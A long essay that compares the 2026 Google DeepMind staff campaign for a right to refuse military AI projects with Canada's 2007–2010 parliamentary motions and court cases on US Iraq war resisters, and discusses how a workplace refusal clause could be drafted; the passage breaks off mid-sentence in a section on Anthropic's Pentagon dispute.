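# Refusing particular AI projects on grounds of conscience: the Canadian war resister votes as a model for AI labs

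## What selective refusal is, and who in AI labs is asking for it

Selective refusal is a form of conscientious objection in which someone who accepts the general enterprise refuses, on moral or religious grounds, to take part in a particular war, contract or application. Military law usually reserves conscientious objector status for people who object to all war, so a soldier who would fight in one war but not another does not qualify, however sincere the objection. Some engineers at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are now in a similar position. They are willing to build the models but not to help with particular uses of them, mostly military ones, and they want a rule that lets them decline that work and keep their jobs.

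The clearest current attempt to get such a rule is at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Staff in its London office are seeking union recognition, and one of their demands is a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 the company removed that pledge from its website (Fortune, 2026), and the push for a union at DeepMind began then. At the end of April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

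Within days the staff had written to management. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that the letter gave Google ten working days to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, or to agree to mediated talks. Besides recognition, the staff want four things:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
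- the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

Google could grant the right to refuse and still keep every military contract it has. The right would change who does the work, while the other demands concern whether Google does it at all. The two aims are easy to confuse because the same people hold both.

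The union announced that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. The number of members is unstated, so the result is weak evidence of support across the whole office. Google made the same point in its first reply, telling Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize".

On 19 May DeepMind's leadership turned down voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the two sides then had 20 working days, extendable by agreement, before the unions could turn to a statutory process. The union says the talks went badly, and its national officer for technology, John Chadfield, complained that management had treated them as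 "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

On 12 November 2026 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can force an employer to recognise a union. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises WIRED's account, which is the fullest. The unions want the committee to confirm they have enough support for a ballot, and the law would oblige Google to respect the result. The organisers emailed all UK staff that day to say they expected the vote in the coming months. They also hope employees of other labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will copy the method in Britain.

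It is unclear whether the committee has granted the ballot, though some coverage suggests it has. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming union election", but gave no date and cited no decision by the committee. The safest reading is that the unions have applied and a ballot is likely, but that the committee has not necessarily ordered one. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) involves the same unions and Google UK, but it concerns an earlier application and predates the 2026 letter by months.

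The reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn wrote that the union would negotiate for all 1,200 employees in London. That makes it hard to explain the difference by supposing that the larger number counts the whole office and the smaller one only the group in the application.

If the ballot takes place, the unions will find it easier to win than they would have a year ago. Since 6 April 2026, they have needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously, that majority also had to include at least 40% of the workers in the group. The organisers are aiming for more than the law requires and hope that over half the office will vote.

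Winning would not give them the right to refuse, however. Under the British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, a union can apply for the legal right to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays". When Google declined recognition in May, its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). By December, Steinhorn reported, Google was arguing on legal grounds that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google appears to be right about what the statute can compel. But an employer can agree to bargain about more, and a recognised union would have regular opportunities to raise the matter. So if DeepMind's staff get a refusal clause, it will probably be because Google agreed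 to one, with wording it could accept.

### Refusing, disclosing and resigning

People who object to their employer's work can respond in several ways, and newspaper accounts of "AI workers in revolt" tend to confuse them.

Objectors can refuse the whole enterprise, as a Quaker conscript does who will not fight in any war. The equivalent in an AI lab would be someone who thinks nobody should build these systems, and such a person has little reason to take the job or to want a refusal clause. An engineer who turns down all military work is refusing only part of what the lab does.

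Selective refusal means that AI lab workers can refuse to work on one application and carry on with the rest. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that may let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance, but they have not asked to stop building Gemini.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, which is different from refusing to work on a project. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, disclosed the terms of the company's employment contract, including a lifetime ban on disparaging DeepMind. Google then said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and by December it was looking at changing existing contracts too. Her disclosure led to these changes,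 but it didn't excuse anyone from a project. Someone can blow the whistle on a project and keep working on it, or refuse to work on it without telling anyone outside the team why.

A person who resigns stops taking part in the work by giving up the job. Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he left over the sale of AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

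One person may do several of these things. Liguori had also resigned, over what she saw as missing human oversight in DeepMind's military contracts. Another engineer, who handed out flyers in the London offices against Google's work for the Israeli government, has brought a legal claim on two grounds. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, he alleges discrimination against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and argues that his emails and leaflets made him a whistleblower. Google disputes his account. The first ground requires proof of what he believes and the second requires proof of what he told people, so he could win on either and lose on the other.

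The DeepMind campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. A strike needs many participants and aims to change what the company does. It therefore differs from a right to refuse, which an individual employee could use even if no colleague joined in.

### Why institutions find it hard to accept

A selective refuser stays in the job and judges each of the institution's decisions separately, accepting some and declining others. Each new contract may bring a new refusal, which managers cannot easily predict from the last one. Other kinds of objection are easier to handle. When an employee resigns, the employer loses one worker and the dispute ends. A disclosure concerns an alleged wrong that somebody can investigate. An army can learn of a pacifist's objection at the outset and permanently assign the person other duties.

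An army can excuse a pacifist without conceding anything about the war it is fighting, but excusing a soldier from that war alone also comes close to an admission, because it treats the view that the war is wrong as at least respectable. A company with a paying customer for a project is probably as reluctant as a general to make that concession.

One refusal leaves a company with a staffing problem, but if most of a team refuses, the project stops and the individual right becomes a veto. Google has some reason to worry about this, because the people who want the right also want the contracts ended. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it worked by drawing attention to a disputed project until keeping it did the company more harm than good. A manager who reads that will not see the demand for a right to refuse as a private matter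 of conscience.

The worry is fair, but it may be weaker than it seems. Google did withdraw from Maven, but Maven continued without it, and Computer Weekly notes that the system has reportedly been used in targeting in the Iran war. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others have signed Pentagon deals similar to Google's. A customer with that many suppliers can usually get the work done somewhere, so the only reliable effect of a refusal is that the refuser does not have to do something he or she believes to be wrong. An employer that does not accommodate objectors may also lose them. Steinhorn says that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that attrition is a major concern for its personnel department. If so, moving an objector to another team could do the company less harm than losing that person.

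The two sides are also closer morally than their quarrel suggests. In April a Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said that the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Both sides accept limits on how AI should be used. They disagree about what those limits are and, more importantly for anyone drafting a clause, about who may decide that a project has exceeded them.

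### What a drafter has to decide

In 2008 and 2009, Canada's House of Commons passed motions supporting American soldiers who had gone to Canada rather than serve in Iraq. The motions backed people who had volunteered for an army and then refused a particular war, without requiring them to oppose all war. An engineer who joins an AI lab and then refuses a particular project is in nearly the same position. But the motions did not bind the government, and in 2010 the House defeated the bill that would have made them law. Canada therefore offers AI labs wording and some political experience to draw on, but not a legal category that anyone has put into practice.

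Whoever borrows from that model, or starts afresh, has five choices to make. The DeepMind demand leaves most of them open.

1. The trigger, meaning the part of the rule that fixes which wars, customers or uses an employee may refuse. The CWU's own statement speaks of a right to refuse "certain projects", which implies a list that somebody has to draw up. Computer Weekly's version of the demand refers only to "moral grounds", which would leave the matter to each employee's conscience.

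2. Participation, or how much someone must contribute to a use before it counts as taking part. "Contribute to" reaches further than "undertake". Gemini is a general-purpose model, one built for many uses, and its builders often do not know what those uses will be. An engineer who makes it better at reasoning has in some sense contributed to whatever the Pentagon does with it, and may never find out what that was.

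3. The claimant. A clause that a union wins for product-focused staff in London would not automatically cover a contractor, or a colleague in California. The drafter must also settle whether a claimant has to show that the objection is sincere, and to whom.

4. Protection. The mildest version forbids dismissal. A stronger one requires accommodation, a change of duties that lets the objector stay employed without doing the refused work, up to the point of undue hardship, where the cost to the employer becomes too great. Pay, promotion and access to interesting projects are separate questions, and an employer can punish someone through any of them without a dismissal.

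5. The link to disclosure. An engineer who refuses a project usually knows something about it, and sometimes what he or she knows is the reason for refusing. The clause can treat the refusal as a private arrangement with a manager, or it can oblige the company to pass the concern to someone with the power to look into it. It also has to fit with whatever else the engineer has signed, which at DeepMind has included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

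## What the Canadian House of Commons voted for, and what followed

Supporters of the American soldiers who came to Canada to avoid the Iraq war could cite a precedent from the Vietnam War. In 1969, Pierre Trudeau's government stopped counting desertion against people who applied for permanent residence from inside Canada. At the time, visitors could apply without leaving the country, and officials considered things like skills, languages and education, according to testimony in the House of Commons of Canada's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration* (2007). An American deserter could therefore enter as a visitor and apply like anyone else, without anyone having to decide whether the war was wrong or whether the deserter was sincere.

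Olivia Chow, a New Democrat MP who led the later campaign in Parliament, told the House that the cabinet first refused to make the change and gave way after a public outcry (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #101 of the 39th Parliament, 2nd session*). She also said that Canada had let 50,000 war resisters stay, which is too high. The figures she had given the committee total 45,711, and they cover all Americans who became permanent residents between April 1965 and November 1972, including 19,846 women, whom the army could not draft.

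By 2004 this route had closed. Even people already in Canada normally had to apply from abroad, and a deserter who went home to apply would face arrest. The Iraq War soldiers claimed refugee status instead, which meant proving that they would face persecution in the United States. By December 2007 the refugee board had counted 37 claims from US citizens who objected to military service. There were probably more resisters in the country. Democracy Now! put the number at up to 200 in July 2008, and a lawyer for one of the soldiers gave a similar estimate two years later.

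### Two motions and a defeated bill

The Commons immigration committee held the first vote on 6 December 2007, three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from two of the soldiers. It recommended, by 7 votes to 4, that the government immediately set up a programme for conscientious objectors who had refused or left service in "a war not sanctioned by the United Nations". An earlier draft had named Iraq. The objectors, with their partners and dependants, would be able to apply for permanent residence if they had no criminal record, and the government would stop deporting them.

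The operative text uses the term "conscientious objectors", while "war resisters" is only the label in the titles of the committee's report and the later bill. The MPs therefore gave the older, more respectable name to people most armies would not recognize as conscientious objectors.

The whole House adopted the recommendation on 3 June 2008, by 137 votes to 110. Every opposition party supported it, and the Conservatives, who governed with a minority of seats, voted against. The Maclean's article *Parliament, in a roundabout way, passes judgment on the war in Iraq* reported that Prime Minister Stephen Harper slipped out before the count, and it predicted that the government would ignore the result. The government was free to do so because a motion of this kind states the opinion of the House, and only an Act of Parliament could have obliged the minister to let anyone stay. The War Resisters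 Support Campaign, in a release on rabble.ca, reported that 64 per cent of Canadians in an Angus Reid poll that month supported the vote.

An election that October brought in a new Parliament, so supporters had to start again. On 30 March 2009 the House passed a second motion to the same effect, by 129 votes to 125. The debate, on openparliament.ca, was partly about Kimberly Rivera, a soldier who had served in Iraq and was facing deportation with a four-month-old baby born in Canada. One opposition MP summed up the government's answer to her as "you should not have enlisted, and you should not have changed your mind". He argued that the immigration minister could already step in for exceptional cases without admitting that the system had made a mistake.

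Gerard Kennedy, a Liberal, sponsored Bill C-440 to turn the motions into law. The bill would have required the minister to let foreign soldiers stay if they had refused service out of "a moral, political or religious objection", according to The Catholic Register's *Court of appeal gives conscientious objector to Iraq war a reprieve*. On 29 September 2010 the House defeated it by 143 votes to 136 at second reading, when MPs vote on a bill's principle before a committee examines the details. The bill never reached the Senate, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *An Act to amend the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act (war resisters)* (2010).

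Support for the resisters barely changed, even when the vote was on a bill, with 137 MPs voting yes in 2008, 129 in 2009 and 136 in 2010. The no vote rose from 110 to 125 to 143. The Conservatives had gained seats in the 2008 election, and their attendance had improved by the time of the bill, when only two of their MPs failed to vote, according to openparliament.ca. The bill failed narrowly, as much because of attendance as principle, since the Conservatives were still a minority and the Liberals, New Democrats and Bloc Québécois could have passed it if enough of their own members had been there.

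### The objection that it was a special favour

Les Linklater, a senior immigration official, made the government's main argument against the motion at the December 2007 committee meeting. He said the motion would create a "unique benefit for some foreign nationals" by letting them apply for permanent residence outside the normal channels. People in unusual cases could already apply on humanitarian and compassionate grounds, and officers judged each application on its merits. Batters, a Conservative member, called the proposal a loophole that would move deserters from a prosperous democracy ahead of refugees who had spent a decade in camps.

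Jeffry House, the lawyer for several of the soldiers, replied that helping 50 or 100 Americans would take nothing from anyone else. If they deserved to stay, he said, it did not matter that other people had suffered more. Chow argued that the normal process did not work for the soldiers, since officials had just confirmed that Canada could deport someone whose humanitarian application was still undecided. A soldier could therefore apply and be in an American military prison before anyone read the file. She also pointed out that the government had run a special programme in 1972 for people already in Canada who did not fit the rules.

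Linklater was right that the motion offered something other immigrants could not get, but so does any rule that protects conscience. It matters more whether the ordinary procedure can deal with the problem, and in this case it could not do so reliably. An AI lab asked for a refusal clause may well answer that staff can already request a transfer. It would then be fair to ask what happens to staff while they wait for one.

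House also suggested a more modest change, but the committee chose the programme instead. Under his suggestion, Parliament could have amended the section on humanitarian applications so that refusing to serve in Iraq counted in the applicant's favour, as one factor for an officer to weigh.

Conservatives also argued that these soldiers had volunteered. Laurie Hawn, who spoke for the defence ministry in the 2008 Commons debate, said that soldiers do not get to vote on their missions and should fight any injustice through their own country's legal system. Chow answered that some of the Vietnam deserters had been volunteers too. Her answer addressed the precedent of Canada admitting those deserters, but not whether a volunteer should be free to refuse a mission.

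The testimony of Phillip McDowell, a former US Army sergeant, is a better reply to the objection that the resisters had volunteered. He enlisted after the attacks of September 2001 to defend his country, served in Iraq, and finished his term in June 2006. The army then called him back against his will under its "stop-loss" policy for another 15 months in Iraq. He offered to serve in the United States instead, but his superiors refused. Although he had volunteered for the army, it is hard to say he had volunteered for that tour.

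### Paragraph 171 and the refugee claims

Meanwhile the soldiers were arguing their cases before the refugee board and the courts. The international convention that Canada applies defines a refugee as someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Punishment for desertion does not normally count as persecution, because nearly every country treats desertion as a crime. The UN refugee agency's handbook, which Canadian courts consult for guidance, allows some exceptions.

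Paragraph 170 of the handbook covers people whose military service would make them take part in action against their genuine convictions. Under paragraph 171, disagreeing with one's government about the political justification for a particular military action is not enough. But if the international community condemns that type of action as "contrary to basic rules of human conduct", punishing someone for refusing to take part could itself amount to persecution. A claimant therefore has to be sincere and also show that the action was objectively of a kind the paragraph covers.

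Soldiers with selective objections had won on this basis before. In 1993 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for Zolfagharkhani, an Iranian Kurd and army paramedic who had deserted because his government intended to use chemical weapons against the Kurds. In 1995 it ruled for Al-Maisri, a Yemeni who was willing to defend his own country but not to fight for Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait.

The leading Iraq cases were those of Jeremy Hinzman and Brandon Hughey. Hinzman joined the US Army in 2000 and gradually came to believe that he could not kill. He applied for non-combat duties as a conscientious objector, and worked in a kitchen in Afghanistan while the army considered his application. The investigating officer accepted that he was sincere but turned him down, partly because he had said he would take part in defensive operations. Hinzman deserted when his unit received orders for Iraq.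 Hughey, who had signed up at 17, objected only to the Iraq war. When he asked a sergeant for help getting a discharge, the sergeant told him to stop thinking so much and reminded him that he had signed a contract.

Hinzman and Hughey both wanted to show that the invasion was illegal. The refugee board refused to hear their evidence, ruling that paragraph 171 concerned what soldiers do in a war, not whether the war itself is lawful. It rejected Hinzman's claim in March 2005 and Hughey's for much the same reasons.

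In 2006, Justice Anne Mactavish of the Federal Court upheld the board's decision. She held that a war's legality could matter for someone who plans or directs it, because such a person can be guilty of a crime against peace. An ordinary foot soldier cannot, so the only relevant question was what he himself would have to do in the war. The Al-Maisri ruling had suggested otherwise, and she admitted the issue was "not entirely free from doubt", but she thought the judges in that case had not considered the position of a low-ranking soldier.

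She also gave the plainest answer on selective refusal in any of these cases. She wrote that outside the circumstances in paragraph 171, there was "no internationally recognized right to object to a particular war", and Canada did not give its own soldiers that right. She allowed that the law might some day recognise such an objection as a basis for refugee status.

The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the soldiers' appeals on 30 April 2007 for a different reason. Sexton (2007), writing for all three judges, held that claimants must first seek protection at home, and must try harder if their country is more democratic. Hinzman had not appealed the army's decision, and Hughey had never formally applied for objector status. The judges therefore declined to decide whether the legality of the war was relevant. The Supreme Court of Canada refused leave to appeal on 15 November 2007 without giving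 reasons, so it never ruled on that question either.

This reasoning is fair to Hinzman, whose objection went beyond Iraq and who might have succeeded on appeal. It is much harder on Hughey, because the army's rules recognised only objections to war in general. The court acknowledged that he "may have more difficulty", but said that nobody could know without an application. In effect, he lost because he had not used a procedure designed to exclude people like him.

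Sexton also answered that about 94% of US Army deserters had received an administrative discharge and were never prosecuted. The soldiers' lawyer objected that this figure dated from before the Iraq war, though he had no newer one. The figure also covered all deserters, most of whom had presumably not denounced a war in public. McDowell later gave the committee the names of five soldiers who had received sentences of 6 to 15 months.

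Joshua Key's case went better because he objected to what he had done and seen in Iraq. He had taken part in at least 70 night raids on Iraqi homes, blowing in the doors with explosives and helping to detain the men. The board believed him and found that the raids showed "a disturbing level of brutality" and might have broken the Geneva Conventions. But it turned him down because the raids did not amount to war crimes.

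On 4 July 2008 Justice Robert Barnes of the Federal Court (2008) held that the board's test was too strict, and that widespread breaches of humanitarian law could support a claim even if they were not war crimes. He wrote that paragraph 171 concerns "unwanted association with objectionable military action", which covers more than taking part in a crime. He also did not require open condemnation by other governments, since countries are often reluctant to criticise an ally or an important trading partner.

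Barnes sent Key's claim back to the board. Key told the second hearing that what he had done to Iraqi civilians was morally wrong, CTV News reported in *Deserter warns of prosecution if sent back to U.S*. The board rejected his claim again in July 2010.

Together, the refugee cases gave soldiers some protection from having to take part in abuses, but very little from having to fight in a war they thought was wrong. An AI lab that adopted the same distinction would let engineers refuse a project because of what the system would do to people, but not because they opposed the customer's war.

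### Hinzman's second case

Hinzman had also applied to stay on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. York University's *Hinzman v. Canada* (2010) explains that such applicants must show hardship, a much lower threshold than persecution. An immigration officer refused the application in July 2008 and three days later rejected his separate request for a risk assessment, the procedure for deciding whether someone would face persecution or torture if deported.

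On 6 July 2010 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously found the humanitarian decision "significantly flawed and therefore unreasonable" (UPI, 2010). The officer had considered only the kind of risk that matters in a refugee claim, but she had a duty to consider all of Hinzman's circumstances, including his "beliefs and motivations" (judgment quoted in CTV News, *Appeal court rules in favour of U.S. war dodger*).

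This was the best result any resister had in the appeal courts, but it was limited. The lower court had asked the Federal Court of Appeal whether punishment for desertion could amount to "unusual, undeserved or disproportionate hardship" when the soldier sincerely objected to a particular war. The judges declined to answer. They required officers to consider the objection but left them free to refuse the application. Another resister, Dean Walcott, won a similar ruling in April 2011 and could apply again.

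### What happened to the soldiers

The government did not set up the programme. On 15 July 2008, six weeks after the first House motion, Canada deported Robin Long. A US court-martial sentenced him in August to 15 months in prison. In September, Hinzman's lawyer told a Canadian judge that the prosecutors had brought up an interview Long gave in Canada, and that soldiers who criticised the war publicly were getting harsher treatment. The judge was troubled enough to postpone Hinzman's deportation. Clifford Cornell had to leave Canada in February 2009 and was sentenced to a year in prison, which the commander of his base reduced to 11 months.

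On 22 July 2010, sixteen days after Hinzman's victory in the Court of Appeal, the immigration department issued Operational Bulletin 202, an instruction to officers on cases involving military deserters. The department reminded officers that desertion is also an offence in Canada, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for a soldier on active service, so a deserter might be inadmissible for serious criminality. Officers also had to consult regional advisers about these cases and keep headquarters informed. In 1969, by contrast, the government had told officials to stop holding desertion against applicants.

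Rivera stayed in Canada for more than three years after the debate about her. She left under a removal order on 20 September 2012, and American authorities arrested her at the border. In April 2013 a court-martial sentenced her to ten months in prison under a plea agreement. By then the House had voted twice for a programme that would have let people in her position apply to stay.

The Liberals, who had supported both motions and the bill while in opposition, came to power in November 2015. They do not appear to have created the programme or brought back the bill, so the resisters who remained still depended on decisions in their individual cases. The 2008 motion's wording is not limited to Iraq, and an MP could use it again for American soldiers who refuse to serve in the 2026 war with Iran. It is unclear whether any of these soldiers have sought refuge in Canada.

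## Deciding what may be refused

The Canadian MPs changed their minds about which wars to cover. In May 2007 Bill Siksay, a New Democrat, asked the Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration to recommend a programme for conscientious objectors to the war in Iraq, "in particular those from the United States of America". His preamble cited Canada's history of welcoming people who refused to serve in illegal or immoral wars. By December the committee had a shorter text by Jim Karygiannis, a Liberal, which didn't mention Americans but still named "the war in Iraq". At the end of the meeting on 6 December, Karygiannis changed those words to "a war not sanctioned by the United Nations". Some members objected, so the committee approved the change in a separate vote before adopting the whole motion.

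Karygiannis wanted the programme to help people from other countries too. Earlier in the hearing of the Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, William Janzen of the Mennonite Central Committee, a church organisation, had described a man who faced conscription in Turkey. Karygiannis supposed that the man did not want to serve in northern Cyprus, which Turkish troops occupy. Janzen corrected him, saying that the man objected to all killing. Karygiannis replied that this was why he had "opened it up to others", including people who object to every war. According to openparliament.ca, when the motion reached the House he returned to the Cyprus example and insisted that the motion was not about the American resisters.

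The new wording probably would not have helped the man from Turkey. It covered service related to a particular kind of war, and a pacifist called up in peacetime cannot cite such a war.

The change made no difference for the Americans, because the Security Council had not authorised the invasion of Iraq. For everyone else, it turned a rule about one war into a general test whose answer would come from an outside body. Les Linklater, the immigration official, had told the committee that the legitimacy of the Iraq war was beyond his department's remit. Under the new wording, his officers could check whether the United Nations had approved a war instead of judging its legitimacy themselves.

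The test was also broader than its author seems to have noticed. Jeffry House, the soldiers' lawyer, had argued that the invasion was illegal because it was not defensive and because the Security Council had not approved it. The motion kept only the second reason. But a country may defend itself without the Council's approval, so on a literal reading the motion also covered a soldier who refused to defend his own country against an invader.

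Brad Trost, a Conservative, pointed out that some Canadian officers had served in Iraq on exchange with British and American forces, and he worried that the motion implicitly condemned them. Karygiannis answered that, to his knowledge, Canada had never fought in a war without UN approval. But Canadian aircraft had bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 in a NATO campaign that the Security Council had not authorised. Anyone drafting a general test for which projects may be refused at an AI lab should first try it on the lab's existing contracts.

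### The "or" in Bill C-440

Gerard Kennedy's bill kept the UN test but added two other ways to qualify. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-440* (2009), a foreign national in Canada could have stayed, with his or her immediate family, if that person:

- (a) had left the armed forces or refused obligatory service because of "a moral, political or religious objection", to avoid taking part in an armed conflict the United Nations had not sanctioned
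- (b) was subject to a stop-loss order to report for active duty; or
- (c) might have to return to service after going home.

Paragraph (a) puts the motion into legal form, with two changes. It expressly includes political objections, and the bill omits the motion's condition that the applicant have no criminal record.

Paragraphs (b) and (c) required no objection and mentioned no particular war. Because "or" joined the three paragraphs, a soldier under a stop-loss order could have qualified even if his unit was going on a UN mission and he just wanted to go home. Phillip McDowell, whom the army had recalled for Iraq under such an order, told the committee that he would have gone to Afghanistan, though not happily, because he thought that war was justified. Paragraph (b) would have let him stay in Canada to avoid either war. Paragraph (c) was even broader. Many countries keep former conscripts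 in a reserve, and on its face the paragraph covered any of them who were in Canada.

Kennedy seems to have meant something narrower. According to openparliament.ca, when he introduced the bill he described people who leave a war the UN has not approved "and who would be subject to compulsion and stop loss". The bill's official summary also mentions only people with an objection. A court might have used the summary to narrow the text, but a deserter's lawyer could have relied on the plain meaning of "or".

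One opponent told the House that the bill would leave Canada unable to remove foreign criminals who were deserters or who owed military service at home, according to openparliament.ca. The same speaker complained that Canada punished its own soldiers for desertion, whether or not the UN had approved the conflict. A supporter replied that a committee could fix any drafting faults after second reading, as openparliament.ca also records. That is the normal process, but the House defeated the bill at second reading, so nobody corrected the text.

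The same slip would be easy to make in an employment contract. Suppose a clause lets engineers decline a project if they object to it on moral grounds, if the company has moved them to it against their wishes, or if the company could move them to it against their wishes. Nearly every engineer could then decline nearly any project. An unwanted transfer may deserve a remedy, but that remedy belongs in a separate clause. Otherwise the employer can fairly say that the right of conscience covers people who have no moral objection.

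### Four triggers and one contract

An AI lab can also choose between naming what it has in mind and writing a general test. A trigger can be:

- a named customer, such as a defence ministry
- a named contract
- a kind of use, such as choosing targets for attack
- the breach of an outside standard, such as the laws of war.

Siksay's text named a war, which is closest to naming a contract. The adopted motion used an outside standard.

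Suppose a lab supplies its general-purpose model through a cloud company to a defence ministry, which may use it on a classified network for any lawful purpose. Four of the lab's engineers do not want to help an army kill people. The installer puts the model on the network. The records engineer tunes it to sort aircraft maintenance logs. The targeting engineer has a security clearance and knows that analysts use the model to propose targets. The hospital engineer works on a separate, unclassified contract for software that schedules appointments at the ministry's hospitals.

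| Trigger | Who could refuse |
|---|---|
| Named customer: "work for the defence ministry" | All four, if the wording covers sales through the cloud company |
| Named contract: "the classified network contract" | The installer, the records engineer and the targeting engineer |
| Kind of use: "choosing targets for attack" | The targeting engineer; the others on the contract only if the wording covers uses the contract permits |
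| Outside standard: "uses that breach the laws of war" | Nobody at first; the targeting engineer later, if she learns of a breach and can show it |

Naming the customer is the simplest rule to apply, because nobody has to find out what the model does. But it also excuses the hospital engineer, whose work has little to do with killing, and it doesn't help a colleague who has to build the same targeting tool for another country's army. The wording must also cover intermediaries. US agencies use a national security version of Claude, the AI lab Anthropic's model, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A clause limited to contracts with the Pentagon could miss that work.

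Naming the contract is more precise, but somebody has to keep the list up to date, and staff may not know that a secret contract exists. The company also has to state in writing that a reasonable person might refuse a particular customer's project, which few sales departments will want.

A trigger based on use comes closest to what most of these engineers object to, but it is hard to apply when the use is secret. The installer has no clearance and cannot prove that anyone uses the model to choose targets. The drafter can avoid this problem by letting staff refuse when the contract *permits* the use, even if they cannot show that it is happening. A contract for any lawful purpose permits target selection wherever it is legal, so the installer would need to know only the contract's terms.

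This version covers a lot of work. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Staff could therefore refuse to work on any new Pentagon contract with that provision, and a lab might complain that the clause effectively singles out one customer. The complaint is partly fair, but the clause covers so much work because the contract permits so many uses. If the customer agreed to exclude target selection, the installer and the records engineer would lose their ground for refusing.

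An outside legal standard protects the fewest people. The contract already forbids unlawful uses, so the engineer has to show, from inside a secret programme, that the ministry is breaking its own agreement. For classified work, basing the right to refuse on the uses a contract permits is probably the best of the four options.

### Who could play the United Nations' part

A lab may still want an outside standard, either to settle what a listed use means or to cover uses nobody thought to list. The United Nations had the advantage in that role that its decisions were public and neither the soldier nor his army controlled them. The United States could veto approval of a war in the Security Council, but because the motion protected soldiers unless the UN had approved the war, a veto could not have taken their protection away.

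International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, is also outside an employer's control. But somebody has to apply its rules, and an engineer about to start work needs a quick decision. Years after the raids in Joshua Key's case, a refugee board and a federal judge disagreed about how serious a breach had to be before a soldier could rely on it. Humanitarian law also barely covers a government's surveillance of its own citizens in peacetime, one of the uses AI staff most often object to.

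Courts can enforce a statute, and the company cannot edit it, but legislatures are slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a clause that depends on existing law will miss some of the uses that worry staff most. A government that wants a disputed use can also legalise it, which would end the engineer's right to refuse.

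An ethics board could rule on a contract before work begins, which neither body of law can do. If some of its members had security clearances, they could read secret terms on behalf of staff who cannot. The DeepMind organisers already want an independent oversight body, though as a separate demand. The board's value would depend on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

The Canadian motion protected soldiers unless the UN had approved the war. A similar clause could let staff refuse certain uses unless the board has approved the contract. A company would then gain nothing by leaving board seats empty or withholding documents, because engineers could still refuse if the board made no decision.

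### When the employer owns the standard

A company's published principles are the easiest standard to adopt, since management has already agreed to them, but the company can later replace them, as Google did. In 2018 Google pledged to rule out weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so. In February 2025 it replaced that pledge with more general commitments to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

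Suppose DeepMind's staff had already won a right to refuse work that broke "Google's published AI principles". In January 2025 an engineer could have used it to decline a weapons project. By March the same engineer, with the same convictions, would have had a much weaker claim to refuse the same project, because Google would have changed the right by editing a web page, without having to negotiate with anyone.

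The company would also have decided what the words meant. Former DeepMind researcher turntrout, who resigned over the Pentagon deal, writes that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". Staff who want the old pledge back evidently disagree.

Even the 2018 text might not have covered the deal that Google signed in April 2026. Google could have argued that the pledge did not apply because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anybody. Staff could have answered that a military "implementation" was enough. Restoring the old pledge, as the organisers want, would not by itself give them a clear trigger.

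A drafter can deal with later edits to the principles fairly easily, by attaching a dated copy to the clause and providing that changes bind staff only if their union agrees. Interpretation is harder, because the company will want the final say on what the principles mean. An outside arbitrator or the ethics board would have to decide that instead.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows what can happen when a company sets limits based on use and keeps to them. The limits were narrow. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing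 the policy.

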